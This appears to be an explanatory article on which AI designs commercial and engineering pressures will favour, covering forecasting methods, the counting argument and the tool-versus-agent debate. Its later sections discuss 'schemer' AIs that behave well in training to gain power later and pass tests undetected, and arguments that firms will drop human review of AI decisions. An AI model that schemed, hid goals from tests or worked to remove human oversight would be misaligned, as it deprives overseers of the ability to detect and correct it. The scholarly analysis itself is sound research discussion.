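# Which kinds of AI systems commercial and engineering development is likely to produce

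## The possible AI systems and the ones that get built

The term "artificial intelligence" covers chess programs, image classifiers, chatbots, software that writes and runs other software, and far more programs that nobody has written. The design space is the set of all AI systems that people could build, described by the properties that distinguish them. Companies and laboratories will only build a small part of it. Which part they build matters to anyone who forecasts the effects of AI or works on its safety, because a program that answers a manager's questions has different benefits and harms from one that runs the manager's department overnight.

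A selection pressure is anything, such as profit, cost, rivalry, law or ease of training, that makes developers more likely to build and keep one design than another. The term comes from biology, but unlike natural selection, AI development depends on the choices of buyers, engineers, executives and legislators, who can change their minds. This is one reason researchers disagree about how far anyone can predict the outcome.

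### From possible minds to probable ones

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the British philosopher Aaron Sloman objected to the search for a single line between things with minds and things without. He wrote that the space "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy", in a passage that Philip Ball reprints in *The Book of Minds* (2022). In his view, it has many breaks, and thermostats, amoebae, chimpanzees and computers fall in different places. Sloman wanted two kinds of work, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy summarises in *The Universe of Minds* (2014) as a survey of what different minds can do and a study of the mechanisms that explain those abilities.

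In *The evolution of what?* (1998), Sloman later supplemented design space with "niche space", the variety of environments, tasks and roles that designs suit. This is useful for commercial forecasting because a market is roughly a collection of niches with prices attached, and a design that fits none of them is unlikely to be built.

Other writers have focused more on the first map than the second. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a chart in which all humans fit in a tiny circle within a vast space of "minds-in-general", and he used the vastness of that space to warn against generalising about all minds. Yampolskiy, who quotes this description, adds that the minds human engineers have designed also occupy only a tiny region, though probably the best explored one. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan also includes forms of intelligence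 that evolution could have produced but didn't.

Mapping what could exist leaves open what will. Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put that further question on a research programme. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, called for systematic thinking about which kinds of AI people could develop, what properties those kinds would have, and in what order they would probably arrive. He also asked how far anyone could rely on the answers. (He cited Shanahan's talk in a footnote, so the two lines of work do touch, if barely.)

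The question of which AI designs come first is worth asking to the extent that important capabilities arrive at different times. Dafoe cautioned that if progress at some point becomes both rapid and broad, most of them will arrive at about the same time, and much of the work on kinds and sequences of AI systems will have been wasted. This could happen if a core faculty of general reasoning, once achieved, quickly unlocked everything else. But he also noted that progress in AI, and in technology generally, has tended to be gradual, piecemeal and uneven. General reasoning, he added, might come in several forms, or might be harder to build than, say, a superhuman surveillance system.

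### Four meanings of "possible"

Arguments about future AI often shift between four sets of designs, each inside the one before: those that are logically possible, those that are technically feasible, those that are affordable, and those that developers are likely to build and many people are likely to use.

A design is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is logically possible but cannot be built. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. A hypothesis whose shortest description takes *k* bits gets a weight of about $2^{-k}$, so simpler worlds get exponentially more weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the result that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent does better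 on the weighted average over all these environments, though another agent may do better in a particular one.

No computer can run AIXI, because its weights depend on which programs eventually halt, and no general procedure can decide that. Leike and Hutter, in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), proved the stronger result that AIXI in its standard form is not even "limit computable", which means that no procedure that keeps revising its answers is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choice. A version that accepts a result within a small margin of the best is limit computable. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also outlines a variant with a cap on computing time. This variant is computable in principle, but it searches exhaustively through programs, and Yampolskiy points out that physical limits on computing rule out brute force for most real problems.

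A design can work and still cost more than it is worth. In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak describe a future they call AI-Fizzle, in which the data and computation a system needs rise so steeply with its performance and reliability that humans remain more cost-effective for most jobs. They compare it to nuclear fusion, which is always a couple of decades away. Hardly anyone would run a system that drafts contracts as well as a lawyer does if it used $5,000 of computing for work that the lawyer does for $800.

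The last step removes designs that anybody could build. To prove that the number of possible minds is infinite, Yampolskiy takes a program and inserts a delay of one nanosecond after every step, then two nanoseconds, and so on. Each variant is a distinct design that takes almost no effort to make, but nobody has a reason to make it, and Yampolskiy notes that the faster variants would dominate in a shared environment. Useful technologies can also drop out at this step. Aaronson and Barak observe that many people blame politics more than engineering for the unrealised promise of nuclear power, and they ask whether AI could fizzle "by political fiat".

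The borders between the sets move as prices fall and laws change, and even the people closest to the work misjudge them. Dafoe recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later.

### How developers make the present systems

Most of the systems now in dispute start from a language model. This is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on a huge body of text. At each position, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 2.3 if that probability was 10 per cent and about 0.7 if it was 50 per cent. The program then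 shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Hardly anyone wants next-token prediction for its own sake. In a reply to a reader of *Five Worlds of AI*, Barak said the standard paradigm is to optimise a measure developers do not particularly care about so that the system picks up abilities they do care about. Developers then refine the trained model for particular kinds of work, which is called post-training. Improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues).

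Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which rewards for results adjust a system's behaviour. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses tic-tac-toe as an example. The player receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and has to find the moves that raise the total. A language model's moves are tokens. The model produces many attempts at a mathematics problem, a checking program scores the final answers, and the training program changes the weights so that the successful attempts become more probable. Nobody has to supply an example of the right method, as imitation requires, but there must be a way to score the result, which is far easier for a proof or a piece of code than for a marriage counsellor's advice.

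A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a short program that runs a loop. The model writes an instruction for a tool, such as a web search, a code interpreter or an e-mail account. The program carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop stops when the model's output marks the task as finished, the budget runs out, or a person steps in. Textbooks on reinforcement learning call any reinforcement learner an agent, even one that plays tic-tac-toe. In arguments about which AI systems will prevail, "agent" has the narrower meaning of an AI system that chooses and carries out sequences of actions toward a goal with little human approval along the way.

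### The properties in dispute

Six properties account for most of the disagreement about where development is heading.

| Property | One end | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Tool AI: gives information or proposals, and a human decides whether to act on them | Agent: acts toward a goal with little human approval along the way |
| Generality | Specialised model: serves one task or a narrow family of tasks | General model: one trained model serves many unrelated tasks |
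| Number of parts | A single model does the whole job | Combined system: several models, programs and people do together what no part does alone |
| Architecture | The transformer, a neural network architecture published in 2017 and the basis of most large language models | Any other architecture, tried or untried |
| Effect on work | Augmentation: raises what a worker can do | Automation: replaces the worker in a task |
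| Reasoning | Chain of thought: the model writes out intermediate steps as text before it answers | Latent reasoning: the intermediate steps stay in the model's internal numbers |

Real products fall between the extremes, and some of their properties depend as much on use as on design. The same model is tool AI when a person approves each step and an agent when the wrapper runs unattended, and an office can use it to help its clerks or to replace them. But the developer fixes the architecture before training, and the customer may never learn what it is. An AI service, which is a system that delivers a bounded result for a task with bounded resources and time, can fall under different categories in the table. For example, a translation service might consist of one specialised model or a dozen agents working within a fixed budget.

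The kinds of AI systems that get built can change within a few years. In 2018 Dafoe described AI systems as still narrow, each good at a particular problem and unable to generalise as broadly as a person. By 2026 general-purpose systems were common enough for Bengio and colleagues to devote an international assessment to them. However, heise online reports that these systems still failed at simple tasks such as counting objects.

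### What does the selecting

Buyers' demand is the most obvious pressure on development, and it can disappear. Ball writes that companies suddenly became interested in expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) in the mid-1980s, but the interest soon faded, and the lull lasted through the early 1990s. Cost acts together with demand, and it includes computing, data, energy, engineers, and the hours people spend checking the system's output.

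Rivalry can push a firm toward a design it would rather not build. Dafoe lists "systematic value erosion from competition" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk. In this scenario, each actor repeatedly faces a steep trade-off between what it ultimately values and the adaptations that would bring it more power and wealth. For example, a laboratory that would prefer slow, supervised systems may release autonomous ones because its competitor has.

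Developers are more likely to build what they already know how to optimise, because it is easier to train. Dafoe notes that capabilities have sometimes jumped when a single large training dataset for a task became available, so today's systems partly reflect which data were available. Liability for harm may counteract the effects of rivalry. A bank that must answer for every transfer, for example, has a reason to keep a person approving them. Law can ban a design or make it expensive. Aaronson and Barak imagine governments treating some AI like drugs, with trials before mass deployment.

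Of the pressures that shape which AI systems get built, researchers' taste is the least visible in market data. Scientists work on what they find interesting and on what their careers reward. Sloman told Ball that real progress on the space of possible minds was too risky in a climate of "constant assessment by citation counts, funding, and novel demonstrations". Under those conditions, an architecture that needs ten years of work without publishable results is unlikely to be developed, whatever its merits. The order of earlier events can also affect which systems get built, an effect economists call path dependence.

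### Two kinds of claim, two kinds of evidence

Sales figures have no bearing on whether a kind of system is possible. One working example or a proof is enough to show that it is, while showing that it is impossible requires an argument that covers every case, such as the one Leike and Hutter gave for AIXI.

To claim that a kind of AI system is likely, one needs to identify a selection process and give evidence of its strength, such as prices, training costs, adoption records, legal rules, or the history of comparable technologies. A single demonstration is weak evidence, and so is the number of untried designs, because developers do not pick designs at random. LessWrong's *Mind design space*, a short reference entry, makes the same point about people. One can confidently say much about a stranger, such as that she feels anger, has the standard senses, and speaks a language, because adaptation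 pressures in the ancestral environment produced those traits. Someone who understood commercial pressures equally well could say much about an AI product without seeing it.

Nobody yet understands the pressures that determine which AI systems get built as well as biologists understand natural selection. Biologists can check their accounts against finished organisms, while AI forecasters have only a few years of products from an industry whose prices, laws and methods kept changing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists the growing deployment of autonomous agents among the key developments of the previous year. This is the right type of evidence for a claim about likelihood, but one year of growth would look much the same whether agents were about to displace tool AI or to settle into a few profitable niches beside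 it.

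## Methods for mapping designs and estimating their likelihood

Forecasters use several methods to estimate which of the possible AI designs developers will build. Some list the designs and ask experts to rate them. Others trace the steps that lead to a design, ask who would profit from it, extend current trends, or work out whether engineers could build it. Each method misses different things, so forecasters often combine them.

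### Morphological analysis

In morphological analysis, the analyst chooses the dimensions on which the systems or futures differ, lists the possible values of each, and discards every combination that contains two contradictory values. Experts then rate the remaining combinations.

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applied this method to the future of AI. Kilian and Bailey worked at the US National Intelligence University, and Ventura at a centre attached to it. The paper's table has 14 dimensions covering the technology, the rivalry around it and the means of controlling it. Four dimensions have four values each and ten have three, which gives $4^4 \times 3^{10} = 15{,}116{,}544$ combinations.

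A single contradiction can rule out many of these combinations. For example, by the paper's definitions, AI that stays about as capable as it was in 2022 can't also leap to superintelligence within days. Capability and speed of transition have four values each, so ruling out that one pair removes a sixteenth of the table, or 944,784 combinations.

The researchers then asked people to rate how likely each value was and how much it would affect society and security. They approached AI companies, universities, organisations that study catastrophic risk, defence and intelligence analysts, and online forums on AI safety. Respondents' employers included OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge. Respondents who reported only basic knowledge gave widely scattered ratings, while those who reported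 more expertise stayed closer to the average.

Two of the 14 dimensions bear directly on what kind of AI gets built.

| Value | Meaning | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | AI stays close to its 2022 level | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Moderate capability | AI becomes steadily more powerful and general | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| AI ecology | Many interacting systems and agents reach human level or beyond together | 0.66 | 0.32 |
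| AGI | One system matches humans in every domain and can improve itself | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Current paradigm | Present machine learning methods scale up all the way | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| New paradigm | Advanced AI needs an entirely new approach | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Hybrid paradigm | Present methods work but need something added | 0.72 | 0.42 |

Respondents thought a combined system of many parts was more likely than a single general agent, but they expected the single agent to have more than twice the impact. They thought leading companies in several countries were more likely to reach advanced AI at about the same time (0.66) than one laboratory or government programme was to have it to itself (0.38). A sudden jump to superintelligence scored 0.45 for likelihood and 0.88 for impact, the highest impact rating in the survey.

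These ratings show little more than which futures the respondents took more seriously. They are not probabilities, because the four capability ratings add up to 2.06, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that some of their values overlap, and they told respondents to judge each one separately.

The team then paired values from different dimensions and used a clustering program to sort 1,120 pairs into groups with similar scores. From these groups they wrote four scenarios. In the first, progress is slow and the world turns inward. In the second, large companies advance faster than the institutions that should manage them. In the third, a network of modest agents becomes powerful together, modelled on Eric Drexler's idea of AI as a collection of services. The fourth, which they judged the least likely and most dangerous,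 is a sudden takeoff in an arms race. The user of a clustering program chooses the number of groups, so another team could have written three scenarios or ten from the same survey.

### From ratings to probabilities

Kilian and colleagues scored each pair by averaging its two likelihood ratings. AGI was rated 0.51 and a competitive transition 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. If these ratings were probabilities, the pair's score could not exceed 0.51, because two events can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is to happen at all. If the two were independent, the pair's probability would be about 0.28.

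An invented example shows what a forecaster has to do instead. Suppose she believes that the leading AI system of some future year has a 0.7 chance of being an agent, a 0.5 chance of being a single model, and a 0.6 chance of descending from the transformer. If the three properties are independent, the chance that the system has all of them is

$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.21.$$

So a design can match the forecaster's best guess on almost every dimension and still be unlikely as a whole. Averaging the probabilities would have given this design 0.6.

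But the properties may not be independent. A single model might suit agents, for instance, because it can keep track of a long task without passing it between parts. If the chance of a single model *given* an agent is 0.65, the same combination gets

$$0.7 \times 0.65 \times 0.6 = 0.273.$$

Because her overall chance of a single model is still 0.5, this change means that the chance of a single model given tool AI must be (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.65) / 0.3, or 0.15. If that seems too low to her, one of her other numbers is wrong. The table shows the resulting changes to the four combinations that descend from the transformer.

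| Design | Independent | With the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, single model | 0.21 | 0.273 |
| Agent, combined system | 0.21 | 0.147 |
| Tool AI, single model | 0.09 | 0.027 |
| Tool AI, combined system | 0.09 | 0.153 |

The three original numbers alone are consistent with any probability from 0 to 0.5 for a single-model transformer agent. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how often the properties occur together, which separate survey questions about each property can't measure.

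### Path models

A morphological table doesn't show how each combination could come about. Path models break an outcome into the events that lead to it. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used fault trees, which place an outcome at the top and join the events below it with AND or OR. If an outcome requires two independent events that each have a probability of 0.5, its probability is 0.25. If either event is enough, the probability is 0.75.

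*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a larger model of this sort. The model builds on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. It represents those disagreements as a graph in which each node is a hypothesis or a quantity and each arrow shows that one node affects another. Users can enter their own probabilities and see how the results change.

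One part of the graph deals with when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive and what kind it will be. The term covers machines that can do, alone or together, almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do. The model has seven routes to it:

- evolutionary algorithms, which breed programs by variation and selection
- present deep learning with ordinary improvements
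- hybrids of statistical learning and hand-designed symbolic reasoning
- designs that draw heavily on cognitive science
- whole brain emulation
- "neuromorphic" systems, which copy the brain's low-level processes without copying a brain
- anything else

A route generally succeeds once it has both enough computing power and the right software. If $H_i$ is the date when route $i$ has the hardware and $S_i$ the date when it has the software, the first success comes at

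$$T = \min_i \, \max(H_i, S_i).$$

The first route to succeed also determines the kind of system. To estimate $H_i$, the model divides a project's likely budget by the price of computation and compares the result with the amount of computation the route needs. For deep learning, one estimate of that amount is based on how performance has improved with computation so far. For evolution, the estimate is based on the computation equivalent to the evolution of animals with nervous systems, adjusted because engineers could do it faster.

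The formula can distort the forecast even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Suppose two routes will both succeed in 2050, but each estimate is equally likely to be ten years early or ten years late. In three of the four cases at least one estimate is 2040, so the earlier estimate averages 2045, five years too early. When two requirements must both be met, the formula uses the later estimate, which makes the forecast too late on average. The model's builders acknowledge both biases and don't know which is larger.

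The graph also contains no loops, so it leaves out some effects that feed on themselves. For example, early AI could make the economy grow and so raise the money for more AI, and heavier spending on chips could make them cheaper. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the series of posts that introduced the model, calls it preliminary and asks readers for criticism. The model is most useful for showing which assumptions two people would have to change to agree, but the probabilities have to come from another source.

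### Incentives and trends

Incentive analysis is one way to estimate how likely a design is to be built. The analyst identifies who chooses the design, estimates what each option would earn and cost that person or firm, and considers how competitors and laws would affect the choice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in his 2022 report on power-seeking AI to argue that developers will have strong reasons to build systems that plan and act.

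A hypothetical insurer can have an AI draft each claim decision for a clerk, whose time costs $1.50 per claim, or let an agent decide alone. If the computing costs are the same, the clerk catches every mistake, and each mistake that gets through costs the insurer $200, then the agent is cheaper when its error rate is below 0.75 per cent, because 0.0075 × $200 is $1.50. A small improvement in reliability could therefore move an industry from tool AI to agents. A law that made customers bear the cost of mistakes could do the same, even if the agent didn't improve.

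Incentive analysis can mislead because a strong incentive to build something doesn't make it possible. Firms would have paid a lot for a reliable autonomous clerk in 1990, but no one could build one. Analysts can also easily find an incentive for whatever has already happened, so the method is more convincing when they state in advance what prices or error rates would prove the prediction wrong.

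To extrapolate, an analyst picks a measurable property of the systems developers have already built, fits a trend, extends it, and looks for limits such as the supply of chips or money. MTAIR's estimate for deep learning is an example. Extrapolation works best over short distances. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) surveyed experts on five scenarios of increasingly powerful AI, and the narrower scenarios had the earliest forecast dates and the least uncertainty. The paper suggests that people who work on narrow systems may be able to forecast the technologies that more extreme scenarios require, without imagining machines that improve themselves.

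A trend provides no evidence about designs that don't exist yet. Extrapolating it also means assuming that the method behind it will keep working. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, most of the researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to general intelligence.

### Engineering feasibility studies

For designs without a track record, engineers can ask whether known science allows them and what building them would take. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, recommends such studies for technologies that advanced AI might develop. It suggests defining the technology precisely, stating how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimating the time or resources they would need.

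Its best precedent is the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, he showed that liquid fuels could provide the necessary speed. His equation is

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln \frac{m_0}{m_1},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed the rocket gains, $v_e$ is the speed of its exhaust, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are its masses with and without fuel. Orbit takes about 8 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 4, roughly that of burning hydrogen and oxygen, the fuelled rocket must weigh about 7 times as much as the empty one. With an exhaust speed of 1, which is closer to gunpowder, it must weigh nearly 3,000 times as much, and nobody can build that. So the equation ruled out one design and left the other open, decades before anyone had to spend money on either.

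Epoch AI also cites Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, which came about 19 years early. It admits that it picked these examples to support its point and that a full list of failed attempts might look much worse. Even a correct study shows only that a design is feasible. For example, no one could have learned from Tsiolkovsky's calculation that the first rocket in space would be a weapon.

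### How the older lists of paths have fared

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five routes to an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement of human cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He thought having several routes made success by at least one more likely, and that AI could plausibly be the first to produce such an intellect.

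So far he has been right about the AI route. Brain–computer interfaces have helped paralysed people to control computers, but they haven't made anyone more intelligent than the rest of us. But "artificial intelligence" was a very broad entry. The list came out three years before the transformer, and it left most design questions open, including whether the leading systems would be agents, language models or something else.

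Whole brain emulation was the most developed rival. Engineers would scan a particular brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, turn the scan into a model, and run it on a computer. This would require very good microscopes and a great deal of computing but no theory of how intelligence works, so it appealed to people who thought such a theory was far away.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive before other AI of about human level, probably within a century or so. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had moved towards human ability over the previous twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries, which would leave plenty of time for emulations to arrive first.

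A single method turned out to work across many fields, whereas Hanson's extrapolation had assumed that each field would progress separately and that the pace would hold. By 2026 general-purpose language models were in ordinary commercial use, while brain emulation had progressed only about as far as insects. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple computer model that correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. But a wiring diagram doesn't record everything that affects how a neuron behaves, and a model that gets some reflexes right is far from a complete copy of the fly.

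In mammals, researchers have mapped fragments of brains and built generic simulations. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion connections. Later that year, researchers at the Allen Institute and their Japanese partners used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons. They built it from general data about mouse brains, so it doesn't emulate any particular mouse. As of October 2026 nobody has emulated a whole mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

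Hanson could still be right, since his prediction was about AI that matches the full range of human abilities. But for emulation to reach that level first, machine learning would have to stall for a long time and scanning would have to progress rapidly. The two routes also aren't independent, because emulation researchers now rely on machine learning to trace neurons in their images, and it would probably contribute to any speedup in emulation.

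### The counting argument

Some writers on AI risk try to estimate what future AI will be like from the size of the design space alone. They picture humans as a tiny circle in a vast space of minds and conclude that, without a strong reason to expect otherwise, the minds people build will be alien. By a similar argument, an advanced AI will probably have a goal that is incompatible with human survival, because most possible goals are.

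*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the best-known recent defence of the conclusion. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, says that the book's central claim is that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that this claim rests on an analogy with evolution. But the book's online supplement also makes a counting argument, that an AI may not pursue what it was trained for "because there are many ways to perform well in training".

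Such an argument needs more than a count. Suppose there are $N_A$ alien designs and $N_H$ human-friendly ones, and that development produces an average alien design with probability $p_A$ and an average friendly one with probability $p_H$. Then the odds of an alien outcome are

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(H)} = \frac{N_A}{N_H} \times \frac{p_A}{p_H}.$$

The number of designs of each kind determines the odds only if every design is equally likely. If alien designs are a million times more numerous but each friendly one is a billion times more likely to come out of training, the odds are a thousand to one in favour of a friendly AI.

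In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) argue that training makes some designs much more likely than others. They dispute the claim that training will probably produce "schemers", AIs that behave well in order to gain power later. The argument for that claim is that schemers can have almost any ultimate goal, so there are "more" of them than of AIs that are simply well-behaved. They show that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that neural networks can't learn to add.

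In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get all 992 examples right. Nearly all of these functions are wrong on almost all the remaining pairs. If training picked one at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but in practice networks do learn to add.

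To show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on unseen data, Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for such failures. The resulting networks scored almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on anything else. Their weights were also close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. Bad solutions therefore exist all around the good ones, but ordinary training still avoids them.

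Belrose and Pope also doubt that training would produce an AI with a separate "slot" that could hold any goal. Such a system would have to retain information that is useless for its present task in case its goal changed, and training tends to produce systems that specialise in the work they do. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

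The best reply is that the critics counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose version of the argument they criticise, says the count should cover the programs a network could contain, since many programs can compute the same function. Suppose a network is a one-megabyte file. If it memorises its examples in a table that fills half the file, the other half can contain anything, which allows about $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ versions. If it instead learns a rule for addition that takes up a thousand bytes, nearly all of the file is free, which allows about $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ versions. By this count, networks that learn the rule vastly outnumber those that memorise, and the argument correctly predicts that networks will learn.

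Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, adds that this makes counting and simplicity the same argument, because a simple program leaves more of the file free. He thinks the argument still favours schemers once an AI is capable of planning and deception, since "any goal at all" is simpler to specify than one particular goal. He accepts that deception takes extra computation, which counts against schemers. The reply preserves the form of the argument, but Hubinger concedes that nobody understands the space of network weights well enough to do the count.

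Carlsmith, whose report on scheming Belrose and Pope criticise, never relied on a strict count. In the version of the argument he prefers, he claims only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so anyone who doesn't know what training favours should take the possibility seriously. He separates this from arguments about what training does favour, and says that if Belrose and Pope have evidence that training disfavours schemers, they should argue for that directly. This is fair. An argument from ignorance can justify worry without justifying a confident prediction, and refuting someone else's argument isn't enough to support Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1 per cent.

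*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses an old puzzle to show why ignorance doesn't produce a definite probability. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer depends on how the chord is chosen, which the word "random" doesn't specify. It is 1/3 if you choose the chord's endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random inside the circle.

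One commenter objected that friendly minds would be rare under almost any reasonable way of sampling minds. The author replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but mice have legs because evolution selected for them. The author still thinks counting gives some evidence, though the evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how developers train AI.

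Addition differs from scheming because developers can check whether a network adds correctly by giving it new sums, whereas a successful schemer would pass their tests. Neither training nor the market can easily select against a fault that nobody can see, so counting arguments are stronger for hidden goals than for most properties in this field. Buyers can see whether a system acts without approval, how many tasks it handles and what it costs to run. For those properties, the number of possible designs matters very little compared with evidence about what developers gain by building each one.

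## The view that competition favours autonomous agents

People who expect agents to prevail argue that buyers and developers gain by removing the need for human approval. Much of their case responds to an objection Holden Karnofsky made in 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was reviewing the Singularity Institute, which wanted to ensure that the first vastly superhuman AI had goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky objected that the institute simply assumed such an AI would be an agent.

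### Tool AI as the default

Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each on things such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. He thought the program isn't trying to maximise anything, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity *P*, given a set of data *D*. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows a person the recommended action, its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the execution. Practically all software could run this way in 2012, so he thought tool AI "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence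 by its nature involves listing and scoring options before acting on any of them.

Karnofsky had already heard two objections that later critics would raise. One was that a tool may need more data than it has, and gathering data is a kind of action. He replied that the tool could treat *D* as fixed, perhaps with a short list of safe ways to collect more data, and otherwise explain to a person what to collect and why. People could drop some review steps once the tool had proved reliable.

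The other objection was that rival teams would build agents to get ahead. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to do this wouldn't apply a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was to secure against unsafe launches. This is a reasonable criticism of the institute's research plan, but it gives no reason to doubt that competitors would build agents.

Karnofsky once guessed that the distinction between tools and agents explained why so few AI experts worried about the risks. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that he later concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. This changed his view of the experts but left open whether tool AI could compete.

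### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that it can't. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only one part gets faster. Suppose a task takes one unit of time. A person needs a share *h* of it to check and approve the work, and the machine needs the rest. If the machine becomes *s* times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

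$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}.$$

As *s* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches 1/*h*. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program in which human oversight causes half the delay. The firm can at most double its speed, however fast the program becomes. If oversight caused a tenth of the delay, the limit would be a tenfold increase.

Removing the person also brings a larger gain as the machine improves. For example, software might take ten hours to prepare a report and a manager might take one hour to review it.

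| Software's time | Total with review | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 11 hours | 1.1 times |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 times |
| 6 minutes | 1 hour 6 minutes | 11 times |

A firm that has little reason to drop the review at the start has a strong reason by the end, even though the manager works as fast as before. Gwern thinks the gain could justify replacing the person with an AI that is worse in many other respects.

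The limit applies to the time each decision takes. A firm that cares more about how many decisions it makes in a day can hire and pay more reviewers, or check only some of the decisions. If the trading firm reviewed one trade in twenty, the average delay from review would fall to a twentieth, and the limit would rise from 2 to 40. But a system that makes the other nineteen trades alone is already close to being an agent. The argument is weakest where speed is worth little, as in drafting a will or designing a bridge.

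Gwern adds that the human reviewer may eventually do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people have since come to contribute little beyond preparing openings. People who approve a machine's choices all day can also lose the skill to judge them. Chess suits this argument unusually well because every game has a clear result. An insurer would find it much harder to tell that its claims clerk had started making the system's decisions worse.

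This view rests on a claim about what people want to buy. Gwern says that drivers want to be at their destination without driving, rather than to have good directions. He accepts that law, fear of rare disasters, and faults that could strike a whole fleet at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

Gwern even doubts that Google Maps is a tool, and calls it a "secret agent". Google presumably tests changes on its users to increase usage and advertising revenue, and drivers who follow the directions change the road traffic that the program then measures. Whether Gwern is right depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The driver still approves each route, and if there is an agent here, it consists of the program, the company's experiments and millions of drivers together. Many companies test products this way, including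 products that nobody would call agents.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that agents will be better at thinking. A system learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute on each problem and which experiments to run, and he counts each of these choices as an action.

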